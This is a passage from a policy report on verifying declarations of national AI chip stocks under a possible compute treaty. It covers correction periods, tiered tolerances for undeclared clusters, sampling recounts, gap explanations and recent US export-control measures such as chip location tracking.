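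### Provisional entries and free corrections

A state could mark each entry in its first declaration as final or provisional. Entries for large data centres might become final within weeks, and those for small holders after two years. Officials could then meet an early deadline without overstating what they knew.

The main drawback is that inspectors would have no fixed baseline for a while, and a government could claim that any hidden cluster had not been counted yet. A cap set as a percentage of the baseline would also shift, as the closure target for American federal data centres did. Negotiators could avoid this by setting the cap as a number of chips. They could also require states to publish old and new figures side by side, as the US Department of Energy did in 2012 when it revised its record of plutonium waste in Idaho.

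A period of penalty-free correction would give officials a reason to keep looking for errors after they had filed. But a government could also hide a cluster, use it, and avoid the penalty by "discovering" it shortly before the period ended or when inspectors came close. A cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the training limit in 2.3 days, so a one-year period would be far too long for a cluster that size.

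Three conditions would make abuse harder:

- The length of the period should depend on the size of the cluster. The draft's timetable could serve as a guide, with ten days for a cluster of 1,000 and two years for one of 16.
- Forgiveness should cover the failure to register the chips, but not any forbidden use of them.
- It should end for a particular site once inspectors ask about that site. The state could still argue that the omission was honest, but it would have to provide evidence.

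Private owners also need a reason to come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips, subsidise electricity for owners who move theirs into monitored facilities, and pay a reduced price for broken chips.

Counting smuggled chips would require a harder political bargain. To persuade owners to report these chips, the United States might have to promise not to use their declarations to prosecute them. It would be forgiving people who broke its export laws in return for a much more complete count.

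### Tighter limits for larger clusters

A single national percentage would treat one large secret data centre the same as an equal number of chips scattered over thousands of offices, which are much less dangerous. The rules could instead depend on what inspectors find:

| What inspectors find | Possible response |
|---|---|
| A miscount at a declared large site | Correct it, and investigate if it exceeds about 0.3 per cent |
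| An undeclared cluster above 1,000 | Demand an explanation within days, with no tolerance |
| An undeclared cluster of 100 to 1,000 | Register it, and demand an explanation if it is found after the correction period |
| An undeclared cluster of 16 to 100 | Register it, with no penalty in the first two years unless someone has misused it |

The 0.3 per cent figure for large sites is an untested assumption from the error budget. "No tolerance" in the second row means that every case leads to questions, not that every case proves cheating.

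The obvious way to abuse such a system is to split a large cluster into small ones to avoid registration. The draft treaty forbids this, but inspectors would also need a rule for counting sites that work together as a single cluster.

States could also declare how uncertain they were about each class of site. An honest estimate would help inspectors decide where to look and make a later correction less surprising. But a state that claimed an uncertainty of 10 per cent for its large sites would have an excuse for 450,000 missing H100-equivalents. It would also have little reason to count more accurately if a poor count gave it a larger allowance.

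Inspectors should therefore base the figure on trial recounts. Suppose a site claims that 0.3 per cent of its entries are wrong, and inspectors look for 1,000 chips chosen at random from the register. If the claim is true, about three should be missing, and the chance of eight or more being missing is only about 1 per cent. This tests only whether the registered chips exist. To look for omissions, inspectors would also have to pick chips from the racks and storerooms and check that they were in the register.

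### Should a state have to explain every gap?

Requiring states to explain gaps is more practical for chips than for plutonium, because a missing chip has a model, an owner and often a serial number. A sales contract, repair record or destruction certificate might show what happened to it. Explanations also help distinguish honest states from dishonest ones, because a false explanation has to match the records of suppliers and buyers.

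But a duty to explain each chip separately could overwhelm the people responsible. If each explanation took an hour, 55,500 missing chips would take one person about 30 years. The Pentagon's F-35 office fell far behind on a similar duty to explain lost aircraft parts. A better rule would require a state to explain each missing cluster individually but let it explain scattered losses in batches, with inspectors checking a sample.

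The agreement should also let a state say that it does not know what happened to some of its chips. Britain and Japan both published plutonium gaps that they could not fully explain. If officials had to account for every chip, some would be tempted to write missing ones off as scrap, as a plant operator can make a plutonium balance close by adjusting the waste figure. Inspectors can at least learn from an admitted gap where the records are weak. They can hold such gaps against the state if the gaps keep growing or all involve the newest chips.

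### How much do small omissions matter?

The case for leniency towards small holders depends on whether someone could combine their chips. An agreement can forgive a university that forgets a few servers if the danger comes from thousands of chips working together, as in the 2025 RAND-linked report by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. But the Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues assumes that developers can train across many small sites. In that case, the 30,000 H100-equivalents that the error budget attributes to small holders' omissions could together exceed the draft treaty's training limit in about nine hours.

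The RAND-linked approach seems more realistic for honest omissions, because the owners have no common plan. But a cheat could scatter chips on purpose to exploit lenient rules, so the agreement needs a limit on the total that small holders omit as well as a limit for each cluster. If inspectors kept finding small unregistered clusters of the same new chip model, they should treat them as one large omission.

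In a paper for a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. One is a confidential "hardware inventory report", in which a developer or data centre operator would list all its chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. The proposal covers hardware "in use". Taken literally, that would leave out chips in warehouses, which are a likely source of large honest errors. Krawec rates the proposal's feasibility as low for now, because it needs an international body with the power to demand the reports.

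Another IAEA tool, the voluntary reporting scheme, could help sooner. It lets states give the agency more than their agreements require, and report monthly or quarterly instead of once a year. Krawec adapts the scheme mainly to AI companies' disclosures about their models, and rates it moderately feasible. Governments could use the same approach to practise counting chips before a mistake had legal consequences. Scher and colleagues also include limited and voluntary declarations in the early stages of a possible path to their treaty. A trial declaration would show which definitions people misunderstood, a problem that took years to emerge in the American count of data centres.

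### Records that could start now

Better records would reduce the number of errors an agreement had to allow for. Suppose the invented state's stock triples to 15 million H100-equivalents in a year, and the state then makes its first declaration. If it had kept no special records and the original error rate of 1.1 per cent still applied, the declaration would omit about 166,500 H100-equivalents. If it had recorded new chips from the start and missed only 0.3 per cent of them, the declaration would omit about 85,500, most of them from the older stock.

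Some of these records are beginning to appear because the United States wants to stop smuggling. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require companies outside the United States that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that controls exports. Until then the service had been largely optional, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

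A baseline needs each chip's identity and location, but the software's coverage is still small. It covered just over 100,000 data centre GPUs at the time of the announcement, about 1.4 per cent of the roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips that Nvidia said it had shipped by late 2025. A chip still in its box cannot report its location, so the company's visits to customers after delivery will remain important.

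A new US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says it should stop companies from getting round export restrictions by using chips in other countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold works out at about 760 H100-equivalents, 47 times that in the draft treaty. It applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the work among connected buildings.

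The rule does not require anyone to make an inventory, but operators will need to know how much capacity each customer uses and where the customer's parent company is based. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Sales there to qualifying American-owned companies are exempt, but the exporter must report them. Licence files and reports could help inspectors check baselines in countries that smugglers may use as transit points. The details may change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

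The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by requiring a security mechanism for chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to impose this requirement (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The options for the mechanism are inspections, statements by companies, and signals that reveal a chip's location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

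The choice between an on-site inventory and a company's statement would make a big difference to a later baseline. An inventory can include spares and broken chips, while a statement repeats any mistakes in the company's records. Rehman objects that the bill's "periodic" audits, unlike random ones, would give a dishonest owner time to move chips. Audits on fixed dates would still catch many honest mistakes.

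The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed a report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported a group of chip bills for the annual defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by the next day congressional leaders had agreed to include three of the bills, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

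All three measures mainly cover chips outside the United States, so they would do little to improve an American baseline. The US government would need a separate register for domestic chips, and owners everywhere would need to record what they sold, repaired and scrapped.
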